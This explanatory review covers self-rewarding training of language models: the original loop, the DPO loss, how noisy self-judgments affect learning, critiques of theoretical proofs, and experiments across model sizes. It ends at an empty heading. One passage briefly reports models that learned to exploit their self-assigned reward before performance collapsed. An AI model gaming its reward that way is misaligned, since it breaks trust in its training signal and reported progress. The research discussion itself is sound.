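# How much self-rewarding training depends on the starting model and its seed data

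## How a self-rewarding loop works and what it starts from

Self-rewarding training uses a large language model's own judgments to improve it. The model writes several answers to each of many prompts, scores them itself, and is then trained to make its higher-scored answers more likely. The resulting model then repeats these steps. Later studies test and amend the version of this loop presented in *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Yuan, Pang and colleagues, 2024).

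Developers usually start a chat model by pre-training it on a large body of text. This yields a base model, which can continue a text but has not been trained to answer requests. Instruction tuning comes next, which *Large Language Models* (2026), an overview for engineers, defines as training on instructions paired with example answers. Many developers then add preference training, in which people compare answers and the model learns from the comparisons. In the best-known version, reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers use the comparisons to train a separate reward model, which stays fixed while it scores the language model's output. Yuan and colleagues object that the human data and the frozen reward model limit how good the language model can become. They reason that if the language model judges its own output, a round that improves the model may also improve its judging,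 which would give the next round better labels to learn from.

But a model that judges badly gives itself bad labels, and each round may start from a worse judge than the last. The result could therefore depend heavily on the starting model and its seed data.

### The seed model and its data

The seed model is the model that enters the first round. Yuan and colleagues made theirs by tuning the base version of Llama 2 70B, an openly available Meta model with 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network), on two small sets of examples at once.

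The instruction seed data was 3,200 human-written prompts and answers from Open Assistant, a public dataset in which people ranked the answers. The team used only first turns in English with the highest-ranked answers.

The evaluation seed data trains the model to grade answers. Each example contains an instruction, an answer and a set of scoring rules, and the target is a short justification followed by a score. Open Assistant has human rankings of answers but no justifications or scores, so the team generated them. They tuned a copy of the base model on the 3,200 instruction examples alone, had it grade the ranked answers, and kept the gradings whose scores put the answers in the same order as the human rankings. They also discarded some of the gradings with a score of 4, the most common score, because the model gave it so often. That left 1,630 examples for training and 541 for testing.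 A starting model that could barely grade would have left very few examples after this filtering, so even the seed data in this recipe depends on the starting model's capability.

The paper calls the base model M0 and the seed model M1, or "Iteration 1", so its three iterations consist of the seed model and two rounds of self-graded training.

### One round, step by step

Each round begins with new prompts. In the main experiments, these were written by Llama 2-Chat 70B, Meta's instruction-tuned version of the same base model. It saw eight example prompts at a time, six from the seed data and two from earlier generated prompts, and filters then removed near-duplicates and unsuitable items. The team fixed this prompt writer in advance to save time. When they had the models in the loop write prompts instead, all of them produced new instructions in 30 out of 30 trials, though the later models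 tended to keep writing and start answering the instructions. The choice of prompt writer therefore probably matters little, but a heavily tuned chat model did have a part in the original experiment.

Next, the model in training samples four answers to each prompt, with enough randomness that they differ. It then judges its own answers using a prompt that sets out a five-point scale. An answer earns one point each for being relevant, covering a substantial part of the question, answering the question's basic elements usefully, being clear and well organised from the standpoint of an AI assistant, and being expert with nothing extraneous. The model writes a justification of up to 100 words and ends with the total. Because scores vary between samplings, Yuan and colleagues had the model score every answer three times and took the average.

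The wording of this prompt made a surprisingly large difference. With the additive scheme, the model trained only on instruction seed data ranked pairs of answers in the same order as humans in 65.1% of cases. With an older prompt that described the five grades as alternatives to choose from, the same model agreed with humans in 26.6% of cases, and its scores correlated slightly negatively with the human rankings.

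From each set of four answers, Yuan and colleagues paired the highest-scoring with the lowest, and dropped the prompt if the two scores were equal. Each resulting preference pair consists of a prompt and two answers, one of them labelled better. This selection rule comes from *Some things are more CRINGE than others* (Xu, Lee and colleagues, 2023), which introduced iterative DPO with a separate, fixed reward model as the judge. In that paper's test on general instructions, a second iteration raised the DPO model's win rate against an older OpenAI model from 50.2% to 53.6%, so repetition can evidently help when the judge never changes. Yuan and colleagues added a judge that changes with the model.

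Round 1 supplied 3,964 pairs and round 2 supplied 6,942. The team trained on each set with direct preference optimization (DPO), starting from the model that had produced the pairs. They also tried a simpler method, adding 11,254 answers with a perfect self-score to the instruction data for the model to imitate. The resulting model won 29% of its comparisons with the plain instruction-tuned baseline and lost 30%. Imitating the best answers therefore gained nothing, and the improvement from DPO seems to have come from the contrast between better and worse answers.

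The new training pairs contain only answers, not examples of grading, so any change in the model's grading is a side effect. Yuan and colleagues suppose that as a model gets better at following instructions, it also gets better at following the instruction to grade. Other researchers train the judge deliberately. In Meta-Rewarding, a successor described in the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), the model also grades its own gradings and learns from those scores. The method was motivated by the concern that a judge that doesn't improve limits the quality of the feedback.

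The team also used an outside model, Anthropic's Claude 2, to decide when to stop training. Every 200 steps, they saved a copy of the model being trained and had Claude 2 compare that copy's answers on 253 validation prompts with the previous copy's. Claude 2 therefore affected how long each round lasted, but not the labels. The method still counts as self-improvement in the usual sense of the term. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (Yang, Xerri and colleagues, 2026) requires only that the process run repeatedly without ongoing human correction, and it allows outside models as teachers or evaluators. But Claude 2's role does make the original result a slightly weaker test of what a model can do entirely alone.

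### The DPO loss

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) starts from the usual objective of preference training, which is to maximise a reward while paying a penalty for moving away from a reference model. The best solution multiplies the reference model's probability for each answer by exp(r/β), where r is the answer's reward and β sets the size of the penalty, and then rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. Solving for r gives β times the logarithm of the ratio of the new probability to the reference model's, plus a term that depends only on the prompt.

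The second ingredient is the Bradley–Terry model, a standard assumption about comparisons. It takes the chance that a person prefers one answer to another to be the logistic function of the difference between their rewards. Subtracting one reward from the other cancels the term that depends only on the prompt, and what remains is a loss that needs no separate reward model:

$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\sigma\Big(\beta\,\big[\Delta(x_i,a_i)-\Delta(x_i,b_i)\big]\Big), \qquad \Delta(x,y)=\log\frac{p(y\mid x)}{q(y\mid x)}$$

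- $N$ is the number of preference pairs, and $i$ counts through them, so $L$ is an average over all pairs.
- $x_i$ is the prompt of a pair, $a_i$ the answer with the label "better" and $b_i$ the other answer.
- $p(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the model in training gives to answer $y$ after prompt $x$.
- $q(y\mid x)$ is the same probability under the reference model, which stays fixed.
- $\Delta(x,y)$ is the logarithm of the ratio between the two, and is positive when training has made the answer more likely.
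- $\sigma$ is the logistic function, $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1.
- $\beta$ is a positive number that controls how strongly the reference model holds the new model back. Yuan and colleagues used 0.1.

In each round of the loop, the reference model is the model that entered the round. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) includes this in its formal description of the procedure. At the first training step, the model being trained is therefore identical to the reference model, both logarithms are zero, and every pair contributes a loss of log 2, about 0.69. Suppose training then raises the log-probability of the better answer by 10 and lowers that of the worse one by 10. With β at 0.1, the expression inside σ becomes 2 and the loss falls to about 0.13. With β at 1, shifts of only 1 in each direction would give the same loss,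 which is why a larger β keeps the new model closer to the old one.

Each update raises the probability of the answer labeled better and lowers that of the other, with a stronger push on pairs that the model currently orders against the label. This makes sense when people supplied the labels. In a self-rewarding loop, however, a wrong label from the self-judge counts as much as a right one, because the formula has no term for the chance that a label is mistaken. The pairs also limit training because both answers come from the model, so the best example available for any prompt is the best of its four attempts.

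### What the first run achieved, and how to measure it

The main measure of these models is the win rate. Yuan and colleagues reported it on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark of 805 instructions. The tested model and a baseline, OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo, both answer each instruction, and a GPT-4 model estimates the probability that the tested model's answer is better. The win rate is the average of these probabilities, so a model equal to the baseline would score 50%. The team also measured judging accuracy, which is how often the self-judge orders two answers as human rankers did. They measured it on the held-back Open Assistant examples, where random guessing would score 50%. A third measure, MT-Bench, uses GPT-4 to score answers to multi-turn questions out of 10.

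| | Seed model | After round 1 | After round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win rate, AlpacaEval 2.0 | 9.94% | 15.38% | 20.44% |
| MT-Bench score | 6.78 | 7.01 | 7.25 |
| Judging accuracy | 78.7% | 80.4% | 81.7% |

The win rate doubled in two rounds. On the same leaderboard, Llama 2-Chat 70B, which shares the base model but was trained with Meta's large collection of human annotations, scored 13.87%, and one version of GPT-4 scored 15.76%. GPT-4 also compared the models directly on 256 other prompts. The round 1 model beat the seed model 55.5% to 11.7%, and the round 2 model beat the round 1 model 47.7% to 12.5%, with the rest ties. Blind comparisons by humans also favored the later models, but they covered only 50 instructions and the judges were the paper's own authors. These are 2024 figures for a 2023 model, so the level of performance is only of historical interest, but later work has tried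 to explain why the model improved.

Win rates are hard to interpret when GPT-4 is the referee because it favors long answers. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois et al., 2024) found that the same GPT-4 model had a win rate of 22.9% when asked to be concise and 64.3% when asked to be detailed. The paper corrects for this with a logistic regression that predicts the referee's preference from the model's identity, the difference in length between the two answers and the difficulty of the instruction. The length-controlled win rate is the regression's prediction when the length difference is zero. With this correction, the two win rates were 41.9% and 51.6%, and the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote between anonymous models, rose from 0.94 to 0.98.

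Length bias in the evaluating judge is a bigger problem for self-rewarding training than for most methods. If the self-judge also scores longer answers higher, every round will teach the model to write more, and the evaluation will count the extra length as progress. Yuan and colleagues published before length-controlled win rates existed, so their win rates are uncorrected, and the average answer more than doubled in length over the two rounds. The correction doesn't fully remove the bias. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) found that changing the length requested of a single model still shifted its length-controlled win rate between 23% and 29%. A gain of a few points is therefore weak evidence of improvement, with or without the correction.

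### What "already good" could mean

Yuan and colleagues acknowledged that they "only ran three iterations in a single setting". They left to further research how the effect would change with more iterations and with language models "with more or less capabilities". Because they used only one starting model, their experiment could not show whether the loop helps only models that were already good.

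The effect of the starting model on self-rewarding training is hard to define because a model can be good in several ways that don't always occur together. The most obvious is size, which is fixed before tuning begins. A model with 70 billion parameters generally has more knowledge from pre-training than one with 3 billion.

Starting models of the same size can differ in how much instruction tuning they have had. Llama 2 70B is a base model, while Llama 2-Chat 70B is a version of it tuned with extensive human feedback. The original loop started from the base model and a few thousand seed examples. Many researchers now start from a model that its maker has already tuned. Qi, Baby and colleagues (2026), in *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning*, do so because a single model has to both write and check solutions, and a base model is poorly suited to following instructions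 for either task. That choice is reasonable, but it obscures how much of the later success comes from the maker's tuning.

Judging accuracy is the property the loop uses most directly, and it is the hardest to attribute to the model alone. It changes with the wording of the judging prompt, as the fall from 65.1% to 26.6% shows. It also depends on whose answers the model is judging. The seed model's 78.7% is for human-written answers, whereas in the loop the model ranks its own. Four samples from one model may be much alike, which would make them harder to rank. However, the loop compares only the best and worst of them and averages three scorings, which should make the task easier. It is not clear which effect is larger.

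A starting model can answer well but judge its own answers poorly. In *Understanding and Mitigating the Fragility of Self-Rewarding Optimization*, Zhu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) ran the ordinary loop for three rounds on four small models and had GPT-5 assess the safety of the answers. Three of the models improved, but Llama-3.2-3B fell from 88.6% to 45.4% on their measure of answer quality. Its answers had not been especially bad at the start, since Qwen-2.5-7B, a model more than twice the size, began lower, at 86.6%, and rose to 90.1%. However, Llama-3.2-3B's judgment of its own answers looked weak. It agreed with GPT-5 in 71.8% of cases at the start, compared with 84.8% for Llama-3.1-8B, which improved.

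Llama-3.2-3B was also the smallest of the four models, so the comparison cannot show whether judging accuracy or size explains the difference. Zhu and colleagues write that the factors behind success and failure "remain poorly understood". Yang and colleagues report similar instability in the wider literature on AI feedback, where the benefit varies with the base model, the model that supplies the criticism and the method of evaluation. To separate the effects of size, tuning and judging accuracy, an experiment would have to change one of them and hold the others constant. These four models come from two makers and differ in too many ways to allow that.

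## What theory predicts about weak starting models

A weak starting model can hold back a self-rewarding loop by judging badly, which puts wrong labels into the training data, or by writing badly, which leaves little worth preferring among its four answers. Theorists have mostly studied these problems separately. Research on noisy preference labels addresses bad judging, and two recent theories of self-improvement describe how a model spreads its probability over possible answers.

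### What wrong labels do to DPO

Suppose a judge orders every pair of answers correctly with the same probability $p$, whatever the pair. Let $s$ be the expression inside $\sigma$ in the DPO loss, taken so that it is positive when training has moved the model towards the truly better answer. A correct label contributes $-\log\sigma(s)$ to the loss and a wrong label contributes $-\log\sigma(-s)$, so the average loss over many labels is

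$$\bar L(s) = -p\,\log\sigma(s) - (1-p)\,\log\sigma(-s)$$

The slope of this function is $\sigma(s)-p$, so the minimum is where $\sigma(s)=p$, or $s=\log\frac{p}{1-p}$. *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels* (Qu, Li and Yuan, 2026) derives the same formula. A judge that is right 50% of the time gives a preference strength of 0, so on average the model learns nothing. A judge at 60% gives 0.41, and one at 78.7%, the accuracy of Yuan and colleagues' seed model, gives 1.31. Before training on evaluation seed data, that model's accuracy was 65.1%, which gives 0.62. The evaluation seed data may have roughly doubled the preference strength that the labels could teach, if accuracy on human-written answers carries over to the model's own.

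These strengths include the factor β, which was 0.1 in the original run, so dividing by β gives the change in log-probability. Training would multiply the odds of the better answer against the other by about 58 at 60% accuracy, and by about 470,000 at 78.7%. Spread over an answer of 300 tokens (the word pieces that a model produces one at a time), the second figure is a change of only about 4% per token.

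The formula describes an average over many similar pairs, in which right and wrong labels partly cancel. A label that no other pair contradicts pushes $s$ without limit, up if the label is right and down if it is wrong. So a judge that is right 50% of the time still does a little harm, because the model moves in random directions as it fits individual labels.

Training with a weak judge also takes more data. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, studied labels that flip at random with a known rate ε. They corrected the DPO loss by subtracting a share of the loss for the reversed label, so that the errors cancel on average. For a simplified class of models, they proved that the remaining error is at most proportional to $\frac{1}{1-2\varepsilon}\sqrt{d/n}$, where $d$ is the number of parameters and $n$ the number of pairs. The first factor is 5 for a judge with 60%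 accuracy (ε = 0.4) and infinite at 50%. Because the bound shrinks with the square root of $n$, matching the bound for a perfect judge takes 25 times as many pairs at 60% accuracy.

In practice, random flips can do less harm than this suggests. *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024) reports results for DPO training with 10%, 20% or 30% of the labels flipped. The resulting models won 83.0%, 81.5% and 79.6% of comparisons with PaLM 2-L, a Google model, while the model without preference training won 47.7%. By the formula, going from 10% to 30% flips cuts the preference strength from 2.20 to 0.85, yet the win rate fell by only 3.4 points, probably because the labels still favored the better response on average. However, Chowdhury and colleagues found that DPO's performance dropped significantly at high noise rates.

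### Why repeated votes help less than they should

Asking a weak judge several times and taking the majority improves accuracy only if the judge is already right more than half the time, assuming its votes are independent. If each of three votes is right with probability $p$, the majority is right with probability $p^3+3p^2(1-p)$. This raises 60% accuracy to 64.8%, leaves 50% unchanged, and lowers 40% to 35.2%.

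| Judging accuracy | Preference strength learned | Accuracy after three independent votes | Pairs needed, relative to a perfect judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 50% | no number is enough |
| 60% | 0.41 | 64.8% | about 25 times |
| 78.7% | 1.31 | 88.3% | about 3 times |
| 90% | 2.20 | 97.2% | about 1.6 times |

The last column applies the factor from Chowdhury and colleagues, which comes from an upper bound, so it is only a rough guide.

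Votes from one model are not independent, because they share the same parameters and judging prompt and differ only in random sampling. Repeating the vote averages out the sampling noise but not the model's consistent mistakes. This also applies to the three scores that Yuan and colleagues averaged for each answer.

Even panels of different models share many errors. A standard approximation treats $n$ votes whose errors have an average correlation ρ as $n/(1+(n-1)\rho)$ independent votes. The nine judges in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) had an average correlation of 0.39, which makes them equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes. All nine were wrong on 51 of roughly 1,000 items, where independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. The ten judges in *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) were equivalent to about 3.5 independent votes. That paper's most accurate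 judges had an average error correlation of 0.56, at which three votes are equivalent to about 1.4 independent ones. Three scores of the same answer from one model are probably equivalent to fewer than that.

Consistent mistakes also break the assumption that $p$ is the same for every pair. Suppose a judge is biased towards longer answers. It is right 90% of the time when the better answer is the longer one, and 30% of the time when the better answer is the shorter one. If the two cases are equally common, its average accuracy is 60%. But DPO would learn a strength of 2.20 towards the better answer when that answer is longer, and 0.85 towards the worse answer when the better one is shorter. Both push the model to write longer answers. More pairs wouldn't help, because they would have the same bias. Average judging accuracy therefore can't always show whether a weak judge will only slow the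 loop down or push the model in the wrong direction.

### A proof that the starting model stops mattering

The label-noise calculation covers a single round. For the full loop, Fu and colleagues claim to have proved that a poor starting model matters less with every round and that its influence decays exponentially. Their measure of the starting model is the policy condition number:

$$\kappa_t=\mathbb{E}_{x}\left[\frac{1}{\pi_t\big(y_t^*(x)\mid x\big)}\right]$$

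- $\pi_t(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the model after round $t$ gives to answer $y$ for prompt $x$. The seed model is $\pi_0$.
- $y_t^*(x)$ is that model's single most likely answer to the prompt, which can be called its favourite.
- $\mathbb{E}_x$ is the average over prompts.

A model that always gave its favourite answer would have a condition number of 1. The condition number grows quickly with answer length because the probabilities of the tokens multiply. If the favourite has 100 tokens and the model gives each a probability of 0.9, the whole answer has a probability of about 0.00003, and the condition number is about 38,000. With a probability of 0.99 per token, it would be about 2.7. The condition number is an average over prompts, and it also depends heavily on the worst prompts. If the favourite has a probability of 0.5 on 99 prompts and one in a million on the hundredth, the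 condition number is about 10,000.

Their result for one round is a lower bound on failure. A model fails on a prompt if the probability of its favourite answer is at most one half. Above one half, a model that always picks the most likely next token is certain to produce its favourite, since every token along the way must also have a probability above one half. Below that level it can miss. The bound is

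$$\text{failure rate}\;\gtrsim\;\sqrt{\frac{\kappa_0\,\log|\Pi|}{n}}$$

$n$ is the number of samples, $\Pi$ is the set of models that training could produce, and $|\Pi|$ is its size. ≳ means that the bound leaves out constants and logarithmic factors. A more diffuse starting model or a larger $\Pi$ raises the failure rate, and more samples lower it.

With a condition number of 38,000 and the 3,964 pairs from Yuan and colleagues' first round, the fraction under the root is above 9 even before the logarithm is included. Fu and colleagues describe a single round as unreliable in this range, yet that first round raised the win rate by more than five points. The two results are compatible because the theorem concerns the hardest possible case. Fu and colleagues constructed a case where most prompts carry no information and the rest have nearly uniform answer distributions, in which one hidden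 answer is about twice as likely as any other. No algorithm can find those hidden answers without a great many samples, but real language models may be far easier cases.

The bound also needs a correction. The proof concerns the probability that the new model gives to the *starting* model's most likely answer, but the last steps mistakenly treat this as the probability of the new model's own most likely answer. An algorithm that ignored its data and put all its probability on one arbitrary answer would never fail by the stated definition, so the theorem can't hold as written for every algorithm. The proof does support the claim that it takes many samples to identify a diffuse starting model's most likely answer.

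For the whole loop, Fu and colleagues give an upper bound on the chance that, after $T$ rounds, the favourite answer has a probability of at most $1-\delta$:

$$\text{failure rate}\;\lesssim\;\frac{S+D_T}{\gamma\,\delta\,\sqrt{n}},\qquad S=c^{-1/2},\qquad D_T=\sqrt{\kappa_0\,(1+\sqrt{nc})^{1-T}}$$

- $\gamma$ is the smallest gap in log-probability between the favourite and the runner-up, over all prompts and rounds.
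- $c$ is the confidence floor, the smallest probability that any model in the run gives to its favourite on any prompt.
- $n$ is now the number of pairs in each round.

The starting model's condition number, $\kappa_0$, appears only in $D_T$, which shrinks exponentially with the number of rounds. The term $S$ remains, and Fu and colleagues call it independent of the starting model. They conclude that repeated rounds overcome a poor start and that the number of rounds required grows only with the logarithm of $\kappa_0$.

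### How much the confidence floor assumes away

The floor $c$ applies to every round from 0 to $T$, including round 0, which is the starting model. The starting model therefore gives its most likely response a probability of at least $c$ on every prompt. Since $\kappa_0$ is the average of the inverse of this probability over prompts, $\kappa_0\le 1/c$.

This undoes most of the result. If $\kappa_0$ is at most $1/c$, the decaying term $D_T$ is never larger than $S$, even after one round, so all later rounds together can at most halve $S+D_T$. The formula for the number of rounds needed has $\log(c\kappa_0)$ in the numerator, which is zero or negative, so it implies that the starting model's influence is negligible from the outset. Yet a weak starting model still does damage, because it forces $c$ down and so raises $S$, which is supposed to be independent of the starting model.

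In the example with 100 tokens, $c$ can be at most 0.00003, so $1/\sqrt{c}$ is at least 194. Dividing that by the square root of 3,964 gives about 3. Unless the gap γ is unusually large, the theorem's upper bound on the probability is then greater than 1 and therefore uninformative. Each extra round also divides $D_T$ by only about 1.15, so shrinking it tenfold would take about 16 rounds.

The intermediate steps have the same problem. Fu and colleagues present a recursion as the core mechanism, showing that the condition number shrinks towards a stable value of roughly $1/c$ plus some further positive terms. But the floor alone keeps every condition number in the run at or below $1/c$. The lemma behind the recursion also assumes that *every* possible answer has a probability of at least $c$. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about $10^{450}$ texts of 100 tokens, so $c$ would have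 to be below about $10^{-450}$. The proof seems to need the floor only for favourite answers, so this stronger assumption is probably unnecessary, but dropping it doesn't repair the main argument.

The idea is still partly right, because a diffuse model does become confident quickly in the ideal case of unlimited data and perfect optimisation. In that case, one round of the update in the theory raises each answer's probability to the power $1+1/\beta$ and rescales the results to sum to 1. Suppose β is 1 and a prompt has three possible answers with probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%. After one round the probabilities are 66%, 24% and 11%, and after two rounds they are 87%, 11% and 2%. The calculation does not need a confidence floor.

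But the order of the answers never changes. If the 30% answer was correct, two rounds have cut its probability by almost two thirds. These theorems define failure as low confidence in the model's top answer, so a model that becomes certain of a wrong answer counts as a success. Fu and colleagues partly acknowledge this when they write that the early rounds don't aim to fit any external preference. They still call the loop self-correcting, which is misleading for anyone who wants to know whether a weak model's answers will improve.

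### The model's own probability as a reward

Fu and colleagues also replace the self-judge's written verdict with a reward equal to the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to an answer. This makes the mathematics tractable, and they defend the choice by citing work in which such rewards outperformed trained reward models on reasoning tasks. The log-probability reward also removes the difficulty that the label-noise calculation describes, because the model can compute it exactly. The reward therefore contains no judging errors, and a starting model that grades badly has no disadvantage.

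The two kinds of reward can push in opposite directions. A log-probability reward favours short answers, because every additional token lowers an answer's log-probability. In the original run, however, the answers grew much longer, so that loop can't have been driven mainly by a preference for the model's most probable text.

Fu and colleagues also cite the original run as agreeing with their prediction of fast early gains followed by a plateau. But its win rate rose by 5.4 points in round 1 and 5.1 points in round 2, so the gains barely slowed, and two rounds are too few to test for a plateau. Longer training can also make a model worse. Yang and colleagues describe research on models that reward themselves by majority vote, in which both the answers and the labels improved at first before performance suddenly collapsed as the models learned to exploit the reward. A guarantee of growing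 confidence doesn't rule this out, since a model can be highly confident in answers that exploit its reward.

### Sharpening and the coverage condition

Much of this mathematics comes from an earlier theory, which is more cautious about weak starting models. In *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2024) ask why training a model on its own output helps at all, since it cannot create information that the model lacks. They propose that a model may hold knowledge that takes a lot of computation to reach. Evaluating the probability of a given answer is easy, but finding the most probable of all possible answers can be computationally intractable. Sampling many answers and keeping the one the model rates highest approximates this search, but it is slow. Self-training does this work once and stores the result in the parameters. They call this sharpening, because it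 concentrates the model's probability on answers that it could already produce sometimes.

Sharpening can only work if sampling turns up good answers. Huang and colleagues measure this with a coverage coefficient, the average over prompts of $1/p$, where $p$ is the probability the starting model gives to its best-rated answer. In their main theorems the rating is the model's log-probability, so the coefficient equals $\kappa_0$. They prove that any method that only samples from the model and looks up the probabilities of those samples must, in the worst case, draw a total number of answers that grows in proportion to the coefficient.

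They also find that a model trained to imitate the best of $N$ sampled answers needs $N$ to be on the order of the coverage coefficient divided by ε to succeed on all but a fraction ε of prompts. With a coefficient of 38,000 and a target of 90% of prompts, that means hundreds of thousands of answers per prompt. A variant of DPO needs only two answers per prompt, but it needs many more prompts and a clear gap between the favourite answer and the runner-up.

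These conditions are stricter than practice requires. A useful loop doesn't have to find the single most probable answer, and Huang and colleagues extend their results to answers that come close, which considerably weakens the coverage requirement. They also note that most of the models they tried produced a correct answer at least once in 50 samples for most prompts. The coefficient of 38,000 is what the strict definition gives for a long answer, where there may be thousands of good ways to phrase the same content.

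Coverage also limits how many useful preference pairs the loop can produce. Suppose the starting model writes a good answer to a prompt with probability $g$ and a bad one otherwise. Four samples contain at least one of each with probability $1-g^4-(1-g)^4$, and only such sets can produce a pair that contrasts a good answer with a bad one. This probability is 75% at $g$ = 30%, 19% at 5%, and 4% at 1%. Out of 4,000 prompts, the strongest of these three models would get about 3,000 informative sets and the weakest about 160. Weak writing and weak judging compound each other, because the self-judge has to order those few informative pairs correctly while its errors on the remaining pairs add noise.

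*A Task-centric Theory for Iterative Self-Improvement with Easy-to-Hard Curricula* reaches a similar conclusion for a related method, in which a model trains only on its outputs that pass a check. A better model gets more of its answers accepted in each round, which gives it more training data and helps it improve further, until the gains level off. The checks in that theory are reliable. A weak model judging its own answers would have fewer good ones to accept and would also accept more bad ones.

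### Two conditions on the starting model

The framework of Huang and colleagues allows the self-reward to be a written verdict, the score that the model gives when prompted to judge, but their guarantees cover only the log-probability. With either reward, the theory requires both coverage and that answers with a high self-reward are good. Huang and colleagues treat this second condition as a hypothesis, supported by the success of earlier experiments. But when they tested Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, choosing among more samples sometimes made the results worse, which they attribute to the model being too poor for its self-reward to give a useful signal. Zhu and colleagues saw answer quality collapse in a self-rewarding loop that started from a Llama-3.2-3B model, but they used a different reward, so this is only suggestive.

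Other theorists avoid the problem by defining ability through confidence. *Theoretical Modeling of Large Language Model Self-Improvement Training Dynamics Through Solver-Verifier Gap* (2025) measures a model's ability to solve by its average uncertainty about its own answers, and its ability to verify by its average uncertainty about the answer it picks as the best of several. Training then closes the gap between the two. This neatly describes how a loop slows down, but again a confidently wrong judge counts as a good one.

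If the self-reward does track quality, Huang and colleagues show that deliberate exploration can replace coverage. Their method adds a bonus for trying unfamiliar answers and uses what it learns about some answers to predict the value of others. For a simple class of models, the number of samples needed then no longer depends on the coverage coefficient and can be exponentially smaller. The standard self-rewarding loop has no such bonus and trains on whatever the current model samples, so the coverage condition applies in full to a weak writer. Exploration wouldn't help a weak judge and could make matters worse, because a model that searches harder for highly rated answers is also more likely to find the ones that its judge overrates.

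Model size affects these bounds indirectly. A larger model has more parameters, which increases $\log|\Pi|$ and makes the bounds worse, but it would usually also have better coverage and judge more accurately. If the theories are right, size itself should matter less than whether the starting model sometimes writes good answers and can recognise them. A small, well-tuned model could then be a better starting point than a larger base model.

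## Experiments that vary model size

Several teams have each run one training recipe on models of different sizes. The smallest models usually gained little. Among the larger models, the gain didn't rise steadily with size, and it varied a lot with the task and the model family.

### The ordinary loop on three sizes of Llama

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models*, came closest to repeating the original experiment at several sizes. They proposed an amended loop, but as a baseline they ran the ordinary one for four rounds on Llama 3.2 3B, Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.1 70B. They tuned the starting models on 5,000 instruction examples from Open Assistant and UltraFeedback, a dataset of scored answers, and on 1,871 evaluation examples. For the evaluation examples, they had OpenAI's GPT-4o grade answers from UltraFeedback and kept the gradings that ranked the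 answers as the dataset did. In the original recipe, a copy of the starting model produced these gradings, so using a stronger model should have helped the 3B model.

GPT-4o also judged the answers on the benchmarks, which included AlpacaEval 2.0, MT-Bench and Arena-Hard. Arena-Hard is a set of difficult user requests, and the judge compares each answer with one from an older GPT-4 model.

| Model | Measure | Seed model | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
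|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B | Length-controlled win rate | 2.99% | 3.93% | 2.74% | 2.57% | 3.37% |
| 3B | Arena-Hard | 1.2% | 1.8% | 1.5% | 2.2% | 2.3% |
| 3B | MT-Bench | 4.06 | 3.91 | 3.87 | 4.08 | 4.03 |
| 8B | Length-controlled win rate | 8.73% | 13.29% | 17.00% | 17.54% | 19.92% |
| 8B | Arena-Hard | 6.3% | 6.7% | 7.7% | 9.4% | 8.8% |
| 8B | MT-Bench | 4.81 | 5.33 | 5.60 | 5.74 | 5.66 |
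| 70B | Length-controlled win rate | 19.96% | 29.42% | 33.51% | 33.14% | 35.57% |
| 70B | Arena-Hard | 13.0% | 26.2% | 29.2% | 34.8% | 38.9% |
| 70B | MT-Bench | 6.06 | 6.66 | 6.86 | 6.98 | 6.93 |

Wang and colleagues say their main comparison of model sizes shows each method's best round, but for the ordinary loop they give the scores after round 4. The difference matters only for the 3B model, whose best length-controlled win rate came after round 1.

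The 3B model hardly changed. Its length-controlled win rate rose by 0.38 points over four rounds, or about three more wins in 805 comparisons, and was below its starting level after rounds 2 and 3. The standard error for a 3% win rate over 805 prompts is about 0.6 points, which is larger than the gain. The model's MT-Bench score did not improve either, going from 4.06 to 4.03. MT-Bench scores each answer by itself, so the difficulty of beating GPT-4 probably does not explain the lack of progress.

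The 8B and 70B models both improved a great deal, and which improved more depends on the measure. The 70B model gained more points of length-controlled win rate (15.6 against 11.2), but the 8B model multiplied its starting rate by 2.3 and the 70B model by only 1.8. Their MT-Bench gains were almost equal, at 0.85 and 0.87. The 70B model improved clearly more only on Arena-Hard, where its score tripled while the 8B model gained 2.5 points. The 70B model also improved faster. It made 61% of its total gain in length-controlled win rate in round 1, compared with 41% for the 8B model.

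These results fit a threshold somewhere between 3B and 8B, but size isn't the only difference between the models. The 3B model belongs to a later Llama release than the other two, and a 7B Mistral model gained slightly more than the 8B Llama model. The failures at 3B that Zhu and colleagues and Huang and colleagues reported also involved Llama 3.2, so much of the evidence that 3B is too small comes from one family of models.

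### Mathematics at 7B and 72B

*Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) found that a tenfold larger model did not gain more from the ordinary self-rewarding loop on mathematics. The experiments started from the 7B and 72B versions of Qwen2.5-Math, Alibaba's family of mathematics models, and measured average accuracy on six benchmarks. Between the seed model and the end of round 3, accuracy rose from 51.9% to 53.1% for the 7B model and fell from 57.1% to 55.8% for the 72B model.

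Neither change means much. The average gives each benchmark equal weight, although AIME 2024 has only 30 problems and AMC 2023 only 40. The 72B model's entire decline comes from solving one fewer problem on AIME 2024 and two fewer on AMC 2023. The 7B model's gain is about as small.

Zhang and colleagues blame the way solutions are judged. A single score for a long solution gives little information about which step went wrong, and they found that scores agreed with human judgments less than pairwise comparisons did. If they are right, using a larger model, at least up to 72B parameters, can't make up for a judging method that suits the subject badly.

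### Puzzles with a known answer

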